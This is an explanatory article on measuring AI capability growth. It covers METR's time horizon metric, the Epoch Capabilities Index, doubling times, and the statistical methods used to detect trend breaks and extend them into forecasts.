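# Trend breaks in AI capability growth and what they do to forecasts

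## Capability trends and what counts as a break in one

A capability trend is the change in a measured ability of AI systems over time. Forecasters use such trends to estimate when AI will reach a given level, such as completing software projects that take a person a month. They plot the best models' scores on a chosen measure against release dates, fit a straight line and extend it until it crosses that level. This gives a threshold forecast, which holds only if whatever drove the past improvement continues to drive it at the same rate.

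A trend break is a lasting departure from the line that previously fitted a measured trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the general ability of the best models grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before it. Anyone who kept extending the earlier line would have underestimated the models that followed.

Most of the evidence on breaks in AI capability trends comes from two measures, one expressing ability as a length of time and the other as a score on an abstract scale.

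### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from about a second to around 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored as a pass or a fail.

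The next step is a curve fit. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ is the model's chance of completing it. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit finds $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, governs how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, the odds of success are simply $h/t$: a model with a one-hour horizon completes 15-minute tasks four times in five and four-hour tasks one time in five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, came close to this pattern. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon about 15.

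The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. A model can also fail some tasks below its horizon and complete some above it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

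The formula uses the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as the same step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This assumes that both steps add the same difficulty, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the assumption fails for tasks of roughly 2 to 30 minutes. The length of the available tasks also limits what can be measured, and for much of 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

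Charts of the time horizon normally have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1 hour is as far from 2 hours as 10 hours is from 20. A straight line on such a chart means that the horizon grows exponentially, by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its slope is naturally expressed as a doubling time, $D$. A horizon that starts at $h_0$ reaches $h_0 \times 2^{t/D}$ after a time $t$, so with $D$ in months it grows by a factor of $2^{12/D}$ a year. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to early 2025, which corresponds to a yearly growth factor of about 3.3. A doubling time of 4 months corresponds to a factor of 8.

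"Twice as fast" is ambiguous here. Between those two rates, the yearly growth factor is multiplied by almost two and a half, but the slope of the line on the chart is multiplied by only 7/4, or 1.75. The second figure is the slope ratio, which is the slope after a break divided by the slope before it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) are useful only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum, so a benchmark can only separate the models in between. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine many benchmarks into a single scale that covers a wider range of capability.

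The index joins tests through models that were scored on more than one of them. In the scores that Epoch AI published with the index, the small model Mistral 7B got 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-4 got 92%. On OTIS Mock AIME, which has much harder competition mathematics, GPT-4 got 1% and GPT-5 got 87%. GPT-4's scores on both tests show how much harder the second is, so Mistral 7B and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale even though neither test separates all three models well.

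Ho and colleagues did this for all models and benchmarks at once, with an equation much like the one for the time horizon:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the ability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ (unrelated to the doubling time above). A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A computer estimates all these quantities together by adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A benchmark's estimated difficulty depends only on how models perform on it, not on how long the work takes humans.

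The scores are only relative, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 has no meaning on its own, but Epoch AI regards a change in the slope of the index as a real sign of faster or slower progress. Refitting the index with new data can slightly change the scores of old models.

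A single number is a crude measure of general ability. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark and worse on an image-based one than their overall ability predicted. Still, the index agrees fairly well with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the horizon ($R^2 = 0.85$), and when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A steady climb in ECI points and steady exponential growth in hours therefore describe much the same trend. Ho and colleagues did not use dates in their fit, so the roughly straight climb they found over time was not built into the method.

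For both measures, analysts mostly fit the line to the frontier, the best score that any model has reached by a given date. They keep each model that beat all earlier ones on release and drop the rest. This excludes the many cheap or small models that developers never meant to set records, but it leaves only a few dozen points or fewer for fitting the trend.

### Extending the line

Kwa and colleagues forecast when a model would first reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose that level partly because new employees tend to become productive after about that long. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, a rounded figure for past growth, eight doublings take 4.8 years, so the first one-month model would arrive in the autumn of 2029.

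Kwa and colleagues' fuller analysis also gave a central date of late 2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers noise from the choice of tasks, the results of the runs and the choice of models, but not a change in the trend itself. They said it left out most of their uncertainty. When they used only models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. The same set of measurements therefore supported dates about two years apart, depending on which past period the future was assumed to resemble.

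AI models improve because developers spend more on computation and find better methods, and a trend line shows the combined effect without separating the two. Ho and colleagues cautioned that their own index may not keep to its current trend, because slower growth in computing power could flatten the line and AI that speeds up AI research could steepen it. They also fitted a line to the data up to September 2024, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier in that year was a reasoning model, a new kind of model at the time.

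Developers train a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Its average error on that task is the pretraining loss. Later stages shape how the model uses what it has learned. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to good scores more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A reasoning model has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example. Working at length takes more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, so developers gained a second way to use computing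 power besides training.

A forecast can be right that the drivers of progress will persist and still be wrong about the pace. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when models answer questions and better software around the models would all keep driving progress through 2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that they had so far, but that Todd's 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were too slow.

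### Level shifts, slope changes and acceleration

A new training method can produce a lasting increase in the growth rate or only a temporary one. Kwa and colleagues raised both possibilities for the faster growth they saw after 2024. Reinforcement learning might keep improving models faster than pretraining had, or it might have given a one-time boost from easy gains, after which growth would slow again. They thought the faster growth was more likely to last.

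The one-time boost is a level shift, in which the trend jumps and then continues at its old rate. In a slope change, the rate of progress itself changes, and the date when this happens is the breakpoint. In continuous acceleration, the trend line curves upward with no single breakpoint. For the time horizon, this means that each doubling takes less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth.

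Suppose a model has a horizon of 1 hour today and the horizon has been doubling every 6 months. The table gives the horizon in hours under each path.

| Path | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Level shift: a one-off doubling today | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Slope change: doublings every 3 months from today | 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
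| Acceleration: the first doubling takes 6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | 2 | 4.3 | 29 | 415 |

The level shift brings every future threshold forward by the same 6 months, while the slope change halves the wait for each threshold, so the time it saves grows with the distance. Errors in measuring the level and the slope differ in the same way. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a horizon overstated by a factor of two would delay the date in the one-month forecast by only 0.6 years, but a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

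Acceleration is the hardest path to recognise. It barely differs from no break at all for the first year and is still close to the level shift after two, but then grows much faster than either. On these numbers the horizon becomes infinite after five years, because each doubling is shorter than the last and all of them together take only 60 months. By definition, an AI would have an infinite 50% horizon if it could do at least half of everything human experts can do, however long it took them. A trend that ends in such an AI must therefore eventually grow faster than any exponential, but there is little data on how sharply it would curve. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) pointed out that one parameter for this curvature, in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, could move the arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

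After six months, the level shift and the slope change in the table both give a horizon of 4 hours, compared with 2 hours on the unbroken trend. Even that gap is within the error of a single measurement. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. One surprising model is therefore weak evidence of a break, but a run of them is much better evidence because the errors are largely shared across models. A suite that happens to contain hard tasks, for example, lowers every model's horizon but barely changes the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those timings could change the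 horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A real break can also combine a jump in level with a change in growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from constant growth to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, the data were best described by two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

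## How fast AI task horizons have grown since 2019

METR's published doubling times for the time horizon range from about seven months to about three. Most of the difference comes from which years' models are included in the fit. The rest comes largely from METR changing its tasks in January 2026, which lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones.

### The seven-month trend

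Kwa and colleagues drew their tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks, the shortest of which take people about a minute. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66 themselves because they needed tasks easy enough to measure models from before 2023. Each of these is a single step that takes at most 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A longer task, at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted to a new format, then write a program that converts it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

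The human timings come from more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. People often failed at the longer tasks. Only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the failures did not count towards a task's length. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time hardly changed. The doubling time could still be biased if the strongest people mostly did the hardest tasks. METR's times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

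The study covered 13 models. Horizons grew from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to close to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is almost 11 doublings in six years, or one roughly every seven months. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

They also remarked that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence was thin. At most eight of the 13 models dated from 2024 or later, and over such a short period two or three strong releases are enough to steepen the trend line. When they left out the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, which is evidence against a speed-up.

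Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend depended on the choice of tasks. They scored the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, the doubling time was shorter than seven months. The researchers suspected that the people who estimated its task lengths had underestimated the easy ones, which would make the early horizons too short and the rise since then too steep.

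The measured horizon also depends on who is timed doing the tasks. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A horizon measured in contractor hours is therefore much longer than one measured in maintainer hours. But if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks, the doubling time does not change.

### Time Horizon 1.1

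METR kept measuring new models through 2025 and at first found growth in line with the older trend. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days so far that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

METR (2026) released a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The revision added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models on the new suite.

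The table gives doubling times in days, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

| Models in the fit | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |
| 2025 only | about 135, to August (ryan_greenblatt) | about 113, from two models |

METR published no doubling time for 2025 alone. The 113-day figure is based on the first and last of that year's models in the new data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months. The doubling time between these two models on the original suite is 115 days, so the new tasks explain very little of the gap between 135 and 113 days.

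The doubling time for all years stayed the same because METR could not easily run the oldest models on the new suite. It kept the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and those early points largely determine the slope of a line that covers nearly seven years. Faster growth at the end barely changes the slope, though it makes the line fit slightly less well. Anyone who looked only at the full series in January 2026 would still have seen a doubling time of six to seven months.

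Comparing the two suites shows how much of the speed-up came from newer models and how much from newer tasks. On the original suite, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the slope 1.8 times as steep. Switching to the new suite multiplies the slope from 2024 by a further 1.23. Most of the speed-up therefore appears even with the old tasks. The second factor is not purely an effect of the tasks, because the two fits use slightly different sets of models.

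New tasks can steepen a trend even when the models are the same. When METR switched from its old task suite to the new one, the horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this mattered much less. The horizons of three models barely differed when METR ran them on the new tasks with the old and new software.

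The new doubling time for models from 2023 on is 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks. METR concluded that the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend, but thought the new suite was better overall.

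### When the pace changed

The models behind these fits improved unevenly. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version had one of 3.6. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only 5 or 6 minutes. The horizon then rose about tenfold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 80 to 90 days. During 2025 it doubled about every 113 days.

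A fit that starts in 2024 therefore begins at the end of a flat period and includes all of the steep one, so its 89-day doubling time is probably too short for the period since early 2025. Growth is steadier on the original suite. GPT-4o's horizon is longer there, at 9 minutes, and the doubling time is about 110 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 115 days afterwards.

Both suites show a change around the middle of 2024 and a similar pace in 2025, but they differ on how fast horizons grew in the first few months after the change. Most of that early growth was across task lengths of 2 to 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. All these figures are based on a few models with wide error margins. For example, the interval for GPT-4o on the new suite is about 3 to 10 minutes.

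### Higher success rates and other subjects

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, so METR also publishes the horizon at 80%. In the original paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons and grew at a similar rate. In 2026, METR still described the two trends as very similar.

The 80% horizon also grew faster after 2024. It rose from about half a minute for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is seven doublings in 23 months, or one every 100 days. But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons had widened. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14 instead of 5. At one doubling every 100 days, the 80% horizon would take about a year to reach 14.5 hours. Some of the widening may be noise, since the 50% figure depends on the few long tasks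 in the suite and the 80% figure on the many shorter ones.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

In 2025 METR also estimated horizons for other kinds of work, using existing benchmarks for which it knew or could estimate how long the tasks take people. In science questions, competition mathematics and coding, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons in other subjects also grew exponentially, but their lengths varied widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The growth rate measured on software may therefore apply to another subject even when the horizon in hours does not.

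### The ceiling of the task suite

Time horizon estimates became much less precise in 2026 because models began to succeed at most of the tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires both tasks the model usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. When a model passes nearly everything, a horizon slightly above the longest tasks fits the data almost as well as one far above them.

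Time Horizon 1.1 helped for only a few months. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times the estimate on the new one, but by the end of that winter METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Human timings were also weakest for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

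Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and warns readers not to take the number literally. The lower end equals METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress. The upper end is 12 times that estimate, which would mean a doubling every three weeks. The model was clearly strong, but the estimate was too uncertain to determine whether the growth rate had changed again.

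In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or eight to ten months of progress at the recent pace. METR published its warning about horizons above 16 hours the same day.

The series had other weaknesses by then. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates, which lowered the published horizon of Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. The record was also incomplete, with no horizons in the spring for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. Each evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least a week or two of work, including checks for models that cheated. If some of the best models are absent, a line through the best published scores can miss a period of faster or slower growth.

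### The November 2026 update

METR introduced its longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concentrated on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results, citing the news site The Information: the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

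That is about 110 days, almost exactly the pace of 2025, and it also fits the earlier scores. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to a 40-hour week takes just under three doublings, or about ten and a half months at that rate, from late November 2025 to early October 2026. The horizon series therefore shows one clear change of pace, around 2024, and fairly steady growth since. The new slope is about 1.8 times as steep as the original seven-month line. News reports had by then begun to describe a doubling every four months as the original chart's finding.

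The long tasks that raised the ceiling also make this slope less certain, because METR estimated how long they take people. An error that grows with task length would change the slope as well as the level. For example, if the estimates are too high by a larger factor for week-long tasks than for day-long ones, the horizon is growing more slowly than it appears.

METR now also uses tasks that do not yield a horizon. METR's (2026) September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the least time. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Such evidence can rank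 models, but it cannot easily be converted into a doubling time.

Progress on work that depends on judgment is even harder to plot as a trend. For the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then graded. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, METR still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show improvement but don't measure how fast it happened, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

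OpenAI similarly found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore best supported for work that a program can check. Even for that work, the trend shows no second speed-up like the one METR found at one developer, Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen almost twice as fast since late 2025 as before.

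## How analysts test whether a trend has broken

A trend line that is allowed to bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, because it can also be straight. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that the trend broke. Analysts have to test whether allowing a bend improves the fit by more than it would in data with no trend break. For AI capability, they often have data from fewer than 20 frontier models for this test.

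### Fitting a line with one bend

In December 2025, Epoch AI ran this kind of test on the ECI. It started with 149 models released over the previous four years and kept only the 17 that had set a record score on release. The index normally starts in 2023, so Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021 by including older models with as few as three benchmark results.

It then fitted this equation to the 17 scores:

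$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

Here $t$ is the release date and $\tau$ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero up to the breakpoint, so the score climbs at $b$ points a year until then and $b + c$ points a year afterwards. The two segments meet at $\tau$. For each breakpoint, ordinary least squares finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the scores. Epoch AI did this for 5,000 candidate breakpoints and kept the one with the smallest sum. It ignored dates near either end of the period, where one segment would depend on very few models.

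The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. If 5 points equal one doubling of the time horizon, as they did at the index's launch, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months before the breakpoint and about every 4 months after it.

The last step is to charge the bent line for its extra freedom. A straight line has two parameters, a level and a slope. The bent line has four, because it adds a second slope and a date. Two standard formulas set the price:

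$$\text{AIC} = n \ln(\text{RSS}/n) + 2k \qquad \text{BIC} = n \ln(\text{RSS}/n) + k \ln n$$

In both formulas, $n$ is the number of data points, $k$ is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of squared gaps between the data and the fitted equation. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well an equation would predict new data from the same source. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates how probable the data are if the equation is right, and it penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does when there are eight or more points. Lower values are better for both criteria.

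| | Straight line | Line with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
| Misfit, $n \ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ | 44.8 | 35.6 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The bend lowers the misfit by about 9. With 17 points, the penalty for its two extra parameters is 4 under the AIC and 5.7 under the BIC, so the bent line scores better on both.

### How strong the evidence is

Epoch AI calculated from the BIC values that the scores are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. This is moderate evidence, enough to raise someone's probability of a bend from 50% to about 85%, or from 20% to about 59%. The straight line also fits well, accounting for 94% of the variation in the 17 scores, compared with 97% for the bent line.

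Epoch AI also used a bootstrap to check whether the result depended on a few particular models. A bootstrap draws new data sets at random from the original one, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of 2,000 such sets and the better BIC in about 80%. Because a bootstrap only resamples existing models, it would not reveal an error in the index that affects a whole generation of models.

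Growth was clearly faster after the breakpoint. The 90% interval for the slope is 6 to 11 points a year before it and 13 to 18 after, with no overlap. The size of the increase is less certain. The interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1, so growth could have sped up by as little as 30% or roughly tripled.

The date is also uncertain. Its interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so 8 April is only the best estimate and need not match any event.

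The slope before the break is the weakest part of the fit. Only six of the 17 models came out before the breakpoint, four of them within 14 weeks around the start of 2022. The record rose from 104 to 119 in those weeks, then by only 8 points in the next two years, so the slope of 8.3 points a year averages a rapid rise and a much slower one. Some early scores are also very imprecise. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, a January 2022 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, runs from 94 to 127. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

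Ho and colleagues had already found a breakpoint in April 2024, but they used an earlier version of the same index, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. METR's time horizons are a better check because they come from different tests, and Epoch AI found that they grew 40% faster from October 2024. An independent reanalysis of METR's record-setting models also found that a bent line fit better than a straight one, but put the bend about six months earlier. The date of the bend is much less certain than its existence. When the line was refitted a few thousand times, each time without a random fifth of the models, half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or before.

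Both information criteria also count the breakpoint as an ordinary parameter, which penalizes it too little. A search over thousands of dates has many chances to find one where noise looks like a bend. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures the research taste of AI systems against that of human experts, used a test that can allow for the search. *TasteVal* fitted separate lines before and after each model release date that had at least three models on either side. It then calculated an F-statistic for each date, which is larger when the second line removes more of the error, and took the date with the largest F. It used a bootstrap to estimate the probability of an F that large if there were no break.

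A search for a break always returns a best date, even when the evidence for a break there is poor. In *TasteVal*, the best date for both measures was 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was released. For the compute multiplier, the F statistic peaked at 26.5, and the probability of a peak at least that high without a break was below 0.1%. For the performance multiplier, the peak was only 7.2 and the probability was 12%, so the researchers kept a single trend line.

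### A bend, a jump or a curve

The December analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. Progress might instead have accelerated smoothly, which is hard to distinguish from a bend using these 17 scores. A quadratic curve, whose slope rises steadily, has a BIC of about 48.6 on the same scores, between the values for the bent and straight lines. The table shows the projections from each equation.

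| Equation fitted to the 17 scores | BIC | June 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50.4 | 157 | 174 | 196 |
| Line with one bend | 47.0 | 163 | 187 | 218 |
| Quadratic curve | 48.6 | 163 | 194 | 243 |

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. This is strong evidence against the straight line, because the score was not used in the fits, which cover 17 models released no later than November 2025. It does not help analysts choose between the bend and the curve, whose forecasts for that month were almost the same. Those forecasts differ by 7 points at the end of 2027, which is about half a year of progress at the faster slope, and by 25 points at the end of 2029.

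Over four years of data, a gentle curve looks much like a slow stretch followed by a faster one, because both are fitted to the same points. The differences between them are smaller than the errors in the scores. No data constrain the curves after the last point, so a forecaster who picks the best fit can be choosing between very different forecasts on the basis of a few tenths of a point in old scores.

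METR's data can also be fitted with curves that give opposite forecasts. On LessWrong, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* found that a quadratic fitted the logarithm of the time horizon much better than a straight line, which would mean that doubling times keep shrinking. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead forecast that horizons would level off in the near future. It combined S-shaped curves for base models and for reasoning, which fitted the existing horizons more closely than METR's exponential but used more parameters. But horizons kept growing through November 2026 at about their 2025 pace.

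For its April 2026 study, Epoch AI ranked curves by how well they predicted models outside the fit. On the ECI, for example, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models. It then repeated this, adding one model to the fit each time. The main measure was the average error on models released up to six months after the last one in the fit.

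The eight candidates were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One interpolated values for the days between records, because a period with many releases can otherwise look like a period of faster progress.

The separate lines performed best on the ECI, the time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI tested whether another curve would do better if it dropped single models or blocks of days. Several accelerating curves remained close, and a six-month test was unlikely to rule them out because they diverge only much later.

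Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted scores best. This benchmark consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. WeirdML V2 might be a real exception. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

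This result limits how far the other three can be generalised. They focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. But a program can also check the answers in WeirdML V2, so checkable answers do not guarantee acceleration.

Epoch AI updated the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models in September 2026. It counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It counted the rest as non-reasoning. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models and by 6 points a year across the 10 non-reasoning ones.

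The gap between the two lines may explain why bent lines place the break so early. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines meet in early February 2024. A bent line cannot jump, so its steep segment must start near that point to pass through the later scores. It could therefore show a breakpoint in the spring of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

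However, progress does seem to have sped up before September. The non-reasoning record rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year hides that difference. Reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models did in the second year. GPT-4's score could be wrong by around 5 points, so the size of the earlier speed-up is uncertain, but the release of reasoning models probably does not account for the whole break.

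### How long a break takes to show

Even a large change in slope takes time to stand out from the errors in the scores. Suppose the time horizon starts doubling every 4 months instead of every 7. It then doubles 3 times a year instead of 1.7, so it moves away from the old trend line by about 1.3 doublings a year.

METR's intervals on its original task suite imply a standard error (the typical size of an error) of about 0.5 doublings for GPT-5 and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Analysts commonly treat a model's distance from the old trend line as meaningful if it is at least two standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about one time in twenty. If the standard error is 0.7 doublings, the gap must reach 1.4 doublings, which takes about 13 months after the break. A model released six months after the break would on average be 0.6 doublings above the old line, which is less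 than one standard error.

More models shorten the time needed to detect a break if their errors are independent. If the old trend and the date of the break are known exactly, the new slope differs from the old one by two standard errors after about 10 months when a new record-setting model arrives every two months, and after about 8 months when one arrives every month. Doubling the number of models saves only about a fifth of the time because models released soon after the break lie close to both trend lines and so do little to distinguish them. Reasoning models set records about once every seven or eight weeks up to June 2026.

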